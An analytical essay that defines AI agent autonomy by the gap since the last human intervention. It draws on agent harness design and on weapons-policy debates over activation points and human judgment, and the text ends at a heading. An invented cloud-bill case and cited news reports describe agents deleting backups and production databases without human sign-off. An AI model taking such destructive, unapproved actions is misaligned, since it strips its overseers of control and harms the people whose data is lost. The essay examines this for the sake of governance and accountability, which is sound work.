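# Defining AI agent autonomy by the last point of human intervention

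## What an AI agent does between human inputs

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a chatbot only replies. Most of today's agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, calls software tools in a loop. Each use of a tool is a tool call, which may run code, send a message or make a payment. An LLM agent can keep working for days after the person who started it has left, so companies, regulators and courts need a way to tell when it is acting on its own.

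People have not agreed on how to define an AI agent's autonomy. Even the word "agent" lacks a standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. There are four competing tests for autonomy. One is based on the last human intervention, where an intervention is any human act that starts, directs, approves, corrects or stops an agent. This test comes from weapons policy, where people have argued over what a weapon does once someone has activated it. The other three are based on how long a task the agent can complete, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how much authority people have given it. Choosing among the tests requires some knowledge of what happens during a run. A run is everything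 an agent does from its start until it stops for good, including scheduled restarts and the work of any further agents it starts.

### The loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes the model as doing the reasoning and the harness as providing the tools and managing the model's input.

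Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle that follows a request. The harness passes the request to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with text, tool calls, or both. The harness runs the requested tools and returns the results to the model, which uses them to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

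Suppose someone types a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass, the model runs the test suite and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the relevant files. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth, it replies in plain text to report the fix. The model chose every command after a single sentence from a person. It could have continued for much longer, because the harness sets no default limit on passes or spending, though Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production.

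That division of labour seems typical. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions and the model made roughly 80% of the execution decisions. So a person has usually decided something about the work, but it is much less clear whether that person decided anything about a given action.

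### Permissions, memory, subagents and restarts

The harness can apply permission rules to the tool calls the model requests. These rules let some tools run immediately, block others, and hold the rest until a person approves. The run continues after a refusal. The model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach.

A rule that lets tools run without asking is a standing permission, meaning that someone has approved a class of future actions in advance. Such permissions have been replacing step-by-step approval. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action manually. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in recent versions start in a mode where a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews most actions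 and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

Long-running agents, those whose runs last hours, days or longer, may lose instructions they received early on. The model works from a context window, a limited store that holds the conversation and tool results. When the window fills up, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that "specific instructions from early in the conversation may not be preserved". It advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness supplies with every request. If a user only types a restriction into the conversation on Monday, the model may be working without it by Wednesday, although nobody withdrew it.

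An agent can also start and instruct other agents, called subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent normally begins with a fresh context window. It works from instructions written by the parent agent, does not see the parent's conversation with the user, and returns only a final report. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents run in the background by default and use the parent's permission mode unless configured otherwise. An ordinary subagent has no tool for asking the user a question, but if one of its tool calls needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session under the subagent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in the session, including the main agent.

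An agent can also restart between human inputs, and few long runs are one unbroken loop. Claude Code has "routines", which are saved prompts that start on a schedule (at most once an hour), when another program sends a request, or when something changes in a code repository. According to Anthropic's guide to routines, the agent runs without approval prompts and may use every tool of the outside services the user has connected, including tools that change data. Every connected service is included unless the user removes it. Messages and code changes appear under the user's name, so colleagues see a human author.

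Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes a mode in which the model, within an open session, chooses when to run next, between one minute and one hour ahead, based on what it has just observed. These recurring tasks expire after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, its scheduled tasks run unattended, without stopping for approval if the organisation's policy allows it, and leave their findings in an inbox.

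A vendor's log may record each restart as a separate session. Because no person acted between those sessions, they count as a single run for finding the last human intervention.

### Where a human can enter

People have six ways into a run.

| Entry point | What the human does | What sets the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Writes the request, or saves a prompt with its schedule | The human |
| Plan approval | Accepts, changes or rejects a proposed plan | A fixed step before the work begins |
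| Per-action approval | Allows or refuses one tool call | The permission rules |
| Question answered | Supplies a choice, a fact or a password | The agent |
| Interruption | Stops the agent or sends a correction while it works | The human |
| Later review | Inspects what the agent has already done | The human, often after a report or alert |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a checkpoint, which is a pause at a predetermined step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, which is a pause the agent initiates. An auditor can verify in advance where the checkpoints are, but escalation works only if the agent recognises that it has reached its limits.

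The evidence on whether agents stop to ask when they should is mixed. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed stretches of Claude Code work. When the agent stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval before an action in 11%, but Anthropic concedes that it may not be stopping at the right moments. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. The researchers judged that these agents lacked the ability to recognise reliably when they should defer to their owner. The two studies covered different systems in different settings, so their findings do not contradict each other. Still, a safeguard that relies on the agent to ask is weaker than one that stops it at a set point.

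Interruption depends on a person watching. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, while a typed correction waits until the current tool calls have finished. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason people interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires following the work closely enough to notice the problem.

Reviewing an action after the agent has taken it is not an intervention in that action, though it can be one in whatever the agent does next. How much a reviewer can undo depends on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them, so a user can restore those files, but Anthropic notes that the copies do not cover changes to remote databases or live deployments. A quick review may also miss the problem. A green status beside a routine means only that the session started and ended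 without an infrastructure error, so the agent may still have failed to do the task.

### Autonomy, capability and reach

People use "autonomous" loosely for at least three properties, and the four tests are hard to compare until these come apart.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. By this definition, a highly capable agent that must consult someone before every step has little autonomy.

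Capability is what the agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) compares an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature. In their scheme, capability limits how much freedom a company can sensibly allow an agent, but does not determine how much the company should allow.

Reach is what the agent's tools can affect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "action space" and includes the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for something close to it, as do Safin and Balta. An agent that runs calculations in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy and almost no reach. Codex has separate settings for reach and autonomy. In OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, a sandbox limits what the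 agent can touch, and an approval policy controls when it must stop and ask. Giving an agent the password to a payroll system widens its reach without making the model more capable or removing any human checks.

Safin and Balta object to treating these dimensions in isolation. Humans catch fewer errors when they intervene less, so an agent with more autonomy needs a narrower reach to work reliably. This is sound advice for configuring an agent, but it doesn't justify merging the two concepts, since trading autonomy against reach requires distinguishing them.

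Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issued the request, which may be another AI system. Under their definition, a subagent that checks every step with its parent agent counts as closely supervised, even if no person has looked at the work for two days. The last-intervention definition counts only human acts, so the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about a run with subagents. For rules meant to keep people accountable, counting only human acts seems the better starting point.

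### What depends on the definition

A definition of autonomy helps decide which systems a rule covers. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises that wording for placing a chatbot and an agent that acts through outside services on one scale, separated only by the degree of human presence. It argues that the two differ in kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead want more gradations. Without them, they argue, rules will hold very different agents to the same standard, which burdens some needlessly and leaves others with too little oversight. Legislators have to set a legal threshold, the condition that decides whether a rule applies, before this dispute is settled, and they have to state what they are measuring.

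The definition also affects who is responsible for an action. Safin and Balta observe that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and more opaque. Zheng and colleagues propose that responsibility depends on how much people delegate. When a person calls an agent for one small task, that person corrects the errors. When people set only the goal and the constraints, failures tend to come from the design. When an organisation hands over decision-making within a policy, the organisation is accountable. The same mistaken deletion could therefore be a user's slip, a designer's error or a management failure, depending on how independently one thinks the agent acted.

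### The cloud-bill example

AI agents sometimes delete data by mistake. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported on a coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, adds that the agent also deleted the backups. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server is said to have erased a finished season. An invented case with exact times is a better test, because every definition can be applied to the same facts.

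On Monday at 09:00 a manager tells an agent to cut the company's cloud-computing bill by 20%. At 09:20 the manager approves the agent's plan and gives it permission to change servers. From then on the agent runs every hour. On Tuesday it starts three subagents. On Wednesday at 10:00 the manager clicks "continue" on a status message without reading it. On Thursday at 03:00 a subagent permanently deletes a backup.

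The last human input, Wednesday's click, came 17 hours before the deletion. The last considered decision, Monday's approval of the plan, came 65 hours and 40 minutes before the deletion. Wednesday's click was a nominal intervention, because the system recorded a human input but the manager exercised no real judgment about what the agent would do next. The hourly wake-ups and the start of the subagents involved no human.

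Under the last-intervention definition, the deletion was autonomous to the extent that it lay beyond the manager's last intervention. If autonomy is defined by task length, it depends on the longest task the agent can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. If it is defined by reversibility, it depends on whether anyone can restore the backup, how much effort or money that would take, and how long restoration remains possible. If it is defined by delegated authority, it depends on whether permission to change servers on Monday included permission to delete a backup on Thursday.

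## The activation point in weapons policy

Navies had guns that picked their own targets decades before anyone had a language model that could send email. Military lawyers and diplomats have therefore argued for a long time about when a machine acts alone. Most of them start from the activation point, the moment after which a system can act without further human input. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most definitions of an autonomous weapon turn on whether it can select and engage targets without human intervention. ("Engage" is the military word for using force against something.)

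### The Pentagon's definition

The best-known weapons policy that defines autonomy by the activation point is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines an operator as a person, so a check by another machine does not count as intervention, and the same is true under the last-intervention definition.

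A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile fired at a particular ship would qualify, even if it steers itself the whole way and nobody can call it back, because a person picked the ship. The two classes differ in who chooses the target, not in how much the machine does after launch.

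The two definitions overlap in some cases because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what someone intends it to do. A drone that can choose among vehicles, but that its commander means to use only against one truck already picked out, fits both definitions if they are read literally. The overlap matters little inside the Pentagon because the directive covers both classes from design through use, as the annotated edition by Scharre (2023) shows. It would matter more in a law that covered only one class.

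The directive also counts a weapon as autonomous when an operator is watching and could override it, provided the weapon can strike without further input. Being able to intervene therefore doesn't count as intervening. This strict rule has large consequences for software, because vendors often describe users as having been in control if they could have pressed "stop".

The United States defended this approach in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, in response to a General Assembly resolution of December 2023. Its main argument is that the definition identifies the function people hand over to these weapons, which differ from others because users can rely on them to select and engage targets. As a result, programmers who decide in advance how a weapon will behave in a fight may have to consider the law of war, which rifle designers are not expected to do.

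A definition based on function does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The submission compares the software in a weapon to the fuel in a rocket: the law of war governs how people use the rocket, whether its engine burns solid or liquid propellant. The United States also rejects "levels" of autonomy and technical criteria, because advances in the field may make them obsolete. This seems right as far as it goes, since a test written around neural networks would miss an older gun that does the same job with simple radar processing, and would probably miss whatever replaces neural networks too.

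Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions still need an update because the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive also has no levels of autonomy, so it gives the same label to a weapon that acts alone for two seconds and one that acts alone for two days. The last-intervention definition keeps the directive's activation point but treats autonomy as a matter of extent, so it can distinguish between these weapons.

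The submission also acknowledges that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, if the operator is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Taking control away from a person can even help. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger is over. For such reasons, the United States prefers to speak of human judgment over the use of force and avoids the phrase "meaningful human control".

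The directive's definition does not mention human judgment, which is covered by a separate requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels" of it. A weapon that cannot fire until someone presses a button is therefore not autonomous under the directive's wording, however little thought that person gives the decision.

### What the definition covers

The United States wrote its definition to describe weapons it already had. One is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. According to Sari, it entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Phalanx searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether the target is destroyed, all without operator input during the engagement. A human gunner could not do this fast enough. The activation point is the moment the crew puts the gun into automatic mode,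 which may be hours before a target appears.

Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a flying munition that attacks radars. Its operators can launch it towards an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, scans for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. The activation point is the launch, since the operators do not intervene after that.

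Both weapons are autonomous under the directive, and neither needs anything that people would now call AI. No person chooses the particular object that either weapon destroys, but people make other choices beforehand, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the working paper. For Harpy, they decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the signal library and set how close a match must be. Sari concludes that target selection is never wholly automated, even in a fully autonomous weapon, and that a definition should distinguish the parts of the selection that people have done before activation from those they have left to the machine.

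The activation test also covers some very simple devices. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, points out that a mine falls within this sort of definition. Once someone has armed it, it goes off under whatever triggers it, with no further human input. The United States counts homing weapons that lock on after launch among those that can select and engage a target. So the phrase "once activated" excludes very little, and the definition depends mostly on the word "select". Sari notes that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves.

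### Two years of drafting at the United Nations

Diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems have tried to agree on a version of the test. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. From 2024 its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

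The draft of 26 July 2024, which Article 36 reproduces, closely followed the Pentagon's directive. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, "after activation, can select and engage a target" with no further intervention by a human operator. Unlike the directive, it also covered weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without suitable human involvement and judgment. Article 36 welcomed this addition as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings. An operator who pressed a button by reflex, as in the American submission, would no longer have kept a weapon outside the definition. The draft listed mines as an exclusion.

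Neither the reference to activation nor the nominal-input clause lasted. Much of the argument over the next two years was about which verbs to use. A later draft added "identify" before "select" and "engage"; the Chair's draft of May 2025 removed it, and the draft of December 2025 restored it. The group also argued over whether a weapon had to perform all of these functions or only one.

Each extra verb in the definition can create a loophole. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages a target without a human, a state could have a person contribute a token step to the identification and argue that the weapon is no longer covered. Partly for this reason, Sari wanted to drop "identify" and read "select" broadly enough to include identification, but the group kept all three verbs.

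By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had also dropped the words "after activation" and used "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" instead. The human now has to be absent from particular tasks, rather than from activation onward as in the July 2024 wording. If an operator adjusts a drone's altitude ten minutes before it chooses something to attack, that is arguably a "further intervention" after activation, but it plays no part in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. The later wording handles this case better because it ties the human act to the targeting decision.

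The same draft had no clause on nominal input, but it did provide that a weapon stays within the characterisation when a human operator sets the target's parameters. It therefore kept the activation point by implication, since it did not treat the later strike as a human decision merely because people had made choices in advance.

The drafting continued almost to the end. A list of documents from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), includes the Chair's new suggestions on this one paragraph, dated 31 August 2026, the first day of the final session, and a revised draft report dated 3 September. The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but the delegates had agreed to stop the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

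Under paragraph 25, which Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a lethal autonomous weapon system now consists of at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". It must be able to find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

| Version | Functions | Where the human is absent | Nominal human input |
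|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Select, engage | After activation | A weapon that needs only nominal input is covered |
| December 2025 | Identify, select, engage | In the execution of these tasks | No clause |
| September 2026 | Identify, select, engage | In operating the system | No clause |

The final paragraph has no counterpart to the nominal-input clause. It consists of an opening sentence and three subparagraphs. In a United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, the Chair described the first subparagraph as two sentences about targets and the second as dealing with the weapon's effects, and the Turkish delegate described the third as leaving room for future understandings.

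The Chair also recorded the group's understandings of the paragraph, two of which bear directly on the activation point. One is that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. This restores part of the effect of the nominal-input clause, because a weapon that could carry on without the operator's click is capable of acting without intervention even if the operator does click. But a weapon wired so that it cannot fire until someone presses a button is not capable of engaging a target without intervention. It falls outside paragraph 25 even if the operator presses the button every time without looking, although the July 2024 draft would have covered it.

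The report requires human judgment and control only over weapons that meet the definition in paragraph 25. If a weapon falls outside that definition because someone clicks to approve without thinking, the requirement doesn't apply, so it can't be used to question whether that person exercised judgment. There is a good deal of evidence from outside the military on how often people approve things without thinking.

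The other understanding is that a weapon is not autonomous when it attacks a "specific group of targets", which the Chair explained as a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects within the class to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. This distinction is the clearest statement in the process of what a human has to do for a choice to count as human, and it is more useful than the debate about verbs.

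Sari also has doubts about the phrase "operating together" in the final wording. Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which suggested that equipment was part of a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said that the new phrase conveys the same meaning, but Sari thinks it may be looser. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that finds the target and the part that confirms it may change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. And since the test is one of capability, equipment might count simply because it could contribute.

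The consensus was weak. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The following week, at the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to decide for themselves what form human control should take. Türkiye had already declared that it read the characterisation as descriptive, and that the report did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, which would be called a standing permission in the case of software agents.

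In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to hold further talks, aiming to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Associated Press account, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes the result as more talks with no firm commitment. Paragraph 25 is therefore not law, but it is the most widely agreed version of the activation test.

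### Whether the judgment can be complete at activation

The activation point is where a machine starts to act alone. Lawyers disagree about whether human responsibility for checking also has to end there.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A person who picks the target can check it before launch, but if the weapon picks the target, somebody has to decide who checks it and when.

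The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (IHL, also called the law of war), wants binding rules for autonomous weapons and explains why in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). As Sari summarises the ICRC's position, humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and such determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Because the weapon selects its targets after activation with no human involved, humans must finish their legal assessment before activating it. The ICRC treats the attack as starting at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period of operation.

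The ICRC wants tight limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the situations of use. It explains its reasoning on targets most clearly in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only while it carries them, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature and ban their use against people. The December 2025 draft would have confined the weapons to military objects, but the draft report of July 2026 had no such restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

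Sari replies that the assessment cannot be complete at activation, because nobody yet knows what the target is. On this account, the attacker verifies a target by gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the thing is a lawful target, and confirming that this particular thing is the one about to be hit, which lawyers call individuation. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. With Harpy, people settle the legal status of hostile radars before launch, and the weapon then gathers the signals, assesses the match and singles out one emitter. The duty to verify therefore continues after activation, and the weapon does part of the verification.

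The two sides hardly differ on the facts. The ICRC itself has described the user of such a weapon as someone who "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", in a passage that Article 36 quotes. The dispute is about whether a person can make an adequate judgment without knowing the specific targets.

A careful person can sometimes do what the ICRC asks. A captain who switches on Phalanx in open ocean, with no civilian aircraft anywhere near, does not know which missile will come, or whether one will, but has good reason to believe that anything the gun fires at will be a missile. A person can be justified in a belief about every member of a class without having encountered any of them. Sari's point that there is nothing to classify at activation therefore does not show that the captain cannot do what the ICRC asks.

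But the captain's belief depends on the sea staying empty and on the gun distinguishing missiles from airliners. If the operation lasted a week, or took place off a coast with an airport, the captain would be guessing. The ICRC's position holds only within the limits the ICRC wants to impose, and it weakens as the operation gets longer or covers a larger area.

Sari's most damaging objection draws on the ICRC's own commitments. The ICRC accepts that attackers must keep validating a target and, as far as feasible, keep gathering information during an attack. If the attack starts at activation, a weapon that selects its own targets must gather and evaluate that information itself. The ICRC can reply that the weapon only establishes facts, which the ICRC allows, and that the human has already made the legal judgment. This reply does not fully support the claim that the human judgment was complete.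 Before launch, the human decided only that the object should be attacked if it is a hostile radar, and someone or something still has to determine whether it is one.

Sari also argues, less convincingly, that if humans must make every legal determination before activation, and the target emerges only afterwards, then no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The ICRC can avoid it by treating the match between a sensor reading and a stored profile as a question of fact. Sari replies that verification mixes fact and law too thoroughly to separate them. That may be true when the target is a bus, but it is much less obviously true when the weapon is matching a radar signal.

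Sari's argument also does not show that the machine's check is good enough. Sari would let a weapon perform part of the verification only if the operator can anticipate how it will perform and can account afterwards for how it did. When Sari wrote this in August 2026, the draft supported that condition by requiring that the weapon's critical functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch found those references missing from the final report. Without them, Sari's account of when the checking happens still stands, but there is less assurance that anyone can rely on a machine to do it.

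Sari's argument about timing is stronger than the ICRC's, but the ICRC is more convincing about limits. The narrower the class of targets, the area and the period, the more a human decision at activation can determine what the weapon does.

### What carries over to other systems

Sari's legal conclusion applies only to weapons, because Article 57 concerns the care owed to civilians in war. But the underlying reasoning about what a person can know does not depend on the law of war. When a person approves a class of actions and a system later picks the particular action, the person has not checked that action, because it had not been chosen at the time of approval. In the cloud-bill example, the manager gave permission on Monday to change servers, and the agent picked one backup to delete on Thursday, so the manager could judge, well or badly, whether to allow server changes but not whether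 to delete that backup.

The Chair's distinction between a group and a category applies fairly easily to AI agents. If the manager gives the agent a list of twelve servers to shut down, the manager has selected them, and the agent is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. If the manager instead tells it to shut down servers that are "no longer needed", the agent selects them.

The ICRC's distinction between a tank and a bus also applies to AI agents, and it may be the more useful of the two for anyone writing permissions. A tank remains a legitimate target after permission is given, while the status of a bus depends on what is happening around it. A backup is like the bus. It may be surplus on Monday and, after a disk fails on Wednesday, the only copy of the company's accounts. Advance approval is worth much less when an action's target can change status like this, and its value falls the longer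 the agent runs.

Sari considers three ways to deal with checks that can only happen after activation: the weapon could return control to a human, perform the checks itself, or break off whenever a strike would raise questions it cannot handle. Sari dismisses the first as self-defeating because it slows the weapon down. That is correct for Phalanx, with a missile seconds away, and some software works at a similar pace, such as a program that blocks a cyberattack in progress. But the objection does not carry over to software without such a deadline. The agent in the cloud-bill example could have left the backup alone at 03:00 and asked the manager at 09:00, at the cost of six more hours of storage.

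## Applying the last-intervention test to software agents

Software agents leave timestamped logs, so the last-intervention definition lets us measure autonomy as a length of time. If an agent acts at time *t* and the last human intervention before that was at time *h*, the gap is *t* − *h*, and the longer the gap, the more autonomous the action. However, "the last human intervention" could mean at least three different moments, which can be days apart in the cloud-bill example.

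### Three readings of "last intervention"

On the last-input reading, *h* is the time of the latest human input of any kind. In the example, the latest input was Wednesday's click on "continue", so the deletion has a gap of 17 hours.

Some scientists already count this way. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM agent that runs measurements on quantum devices. They count any message the operator sends after granting autonomy, "however minor", as an intervention, unless it was resent because of an outage. They had good reason to be strict, because under a looser rule they might have ignored a message that changed a result. In one session the agent searched too narrow a range and concluded that a device did not superconduct. A single message pointing out that it had not covered the whole range was enough for it to find the superconductor.

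The rule is strict only because Gomez and colleagues were testing how much the agent could do alone, so counting every message as an intervention made their claim harder to support. A company that wants to show it was in control has an incentive to count every stray click, since each one shortens the gap between the last human intervention and the agent's action.

On the last-decision reading, *h* is the time of the latest decision that covered what the agent did and was made by someone who knew enough to judge. Wednesday's click doesn't count because the manager had not read the message. Monday's approval of the plan was informed, so if permission to change servers included permission to delete a backup, the gap is 65 hours and 40 minutes. If it didn't, no human decision covered the deletion and *h* is undefined. The sensible convention is then to treat the action as wholly autonomous.

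An informed decision is also an input, so the last-decision gap is always at least as long as the last-input gap. An auditor who has only a record of clicks can therefore establish a minimum for the last-decision gap.

On the last-chance reading, *h* is the latest moment at which somebody could have found out that the action was coming and had both a working way to stop it and enough time to do so. Suppose the manager had the agent's dashboard open until 18:00 on Wednesday, and it listed the backup for deletion that night. The gap is then nine hours. If the subagent instead chose the backup only at 02:59, nobody had a chance to stop that deletion specifically, although the manager could have shut down the whole run at 18:00.

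The last chance to intervene can also come very early. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Four ran on their own but had no documented way to stop them. Two browser agents gave users no way to get involved between sending a request and getting the result, so the last chance to intervene came when the user sent the request.

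The readings give different answers because being present, making a judgment and being able to intervene are separate things. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon can be autonomous even when an operator could override it, which rules out the last-chance reading. That seems right for a definition of autonomy, because an unused chance to intervene adds no human judgment to the action. The unused chance may still matter a great deal for blame, since a manager who had nine hours to stop a deletion and never looked may be at fault even though the agent acted autonomously. The last-decision reading is the best of the three for defining autonomy, but also the hardest to apply, because it requires evidence of what the manager saw and understood.

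It is also unclear whether setting up an agent counts as intervening. *MatHarness* (2026), on an agent for computational materials science, separates one-time interventions, including corrections that people wrote into reusable instructions (such as a rule protecting shared processors), from those that recur in every run. It argues that only the recurring kind measures the agent's continuing autonomy. That works well for estimating how much staff time an agent needs. But as a measure of autonomy, it makes the agent appear more autonomous each time someone turns a repeated correction into a written rule, even though the agent is now following one more human decision. The last-decision reading would count the rule as a human decision about any action it clearly covers, dated to when someone wrote it. The gap between the last human decision and a well-governed action could then be several months,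 which suggests that hours are not always the right unit.

### Hours, tool calls or choices

Another way to measure the gap is to count what the agent did between *h* and *t*. Suppose the cloud-bill agent and its subagents made 20 tool calls in each hourly cycle. Suppose they also made four choices that a careful manager would have wanted to make personally: to look for savings beyond the servers, to divide the work among subagents, to treat the backup as surplus, and to delete it rather than move it to cheaper storage. They made the last two after Wednesday's click.

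| Unit | Since Wednesday's click | Since Monday's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 17 hours | 65 hours 40 minutes |
| Tool calls | 340 | 1,300 |
| Consequential choices | 2 | 4 |

Clock time matters most when conditions may change while the agent works, as when a surplus backup becomes the only copy. It also includes hours in which the agent does nothing. In one session described by Gomez and colleagues, their agent stopped over a safety concern and waited 11.4 hours for the operator's decision. They exclude such waits from the agent's "active time", which is fair if the aim is to measure how much it did alone. But the facts behind an approval can change while an agent is idle, so a rule about stale approvals should use the full clock time.

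*Minimal Oversight* (2026) calculates how long a system can be expected to run without human intervention by dividing a performance buffer by the rate at which performance drifts downwards. A system with a buffer of ten points that loses two points a day would have an "autonomy time" of five days. The formula depends on steady drift. When drift is negligible and random variation dominates, the average time is not finite. The formula is also of little use in a case like the backup, where an agent that was otherwise performing well took one bad action.

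Tool calls measure activity more directly. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions Claude Code took before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, among users more broadly, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Experts' prompts typically led to about 12 actions, and novices' to about five. Anthropic's classifier rated people as expert partly for giving precise directions, so longer runs of tool calls can result from better human instructions.

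Tool calls also vary in size. One call can read a single file or run a script that deletes a thousand, so a developer could shorten the gap by bundling actions together, without any more human involvement. The company running the harness is usually better placed to measure the gap than the company supplying the model. For example, Anthropic could follow whole workflows in Claude Code, but for agents that customers had built on its models, it analysed tool calls in isolation and could not reconstruct the sequence.

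Consequential decisions are the unit closest to what people care about. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a work on chemistry agents, proposes a human-intervention rate that divides the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. A workflow with 20 consequential decisions and four checks would score 0.2. Because the rate ignores when the checks happen, four checks in the first hour followed by two days of unsupervised work would score the same as four checks spread evenly. The gap would differ between these two cases because it is measured from the last check.

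It is hard to decide which choices are consequential. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and sort them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it, including which commands to run). Deleting the backup could count as either. If a regulator counted only planning decisions, a company could leave out the deletion by describing it as one command among hundreds. It is probably most practical to record clock time and tool calls automatically, and to reconstruct the consequential choices only when something has gone wrong.

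### Five levels based on the user's role

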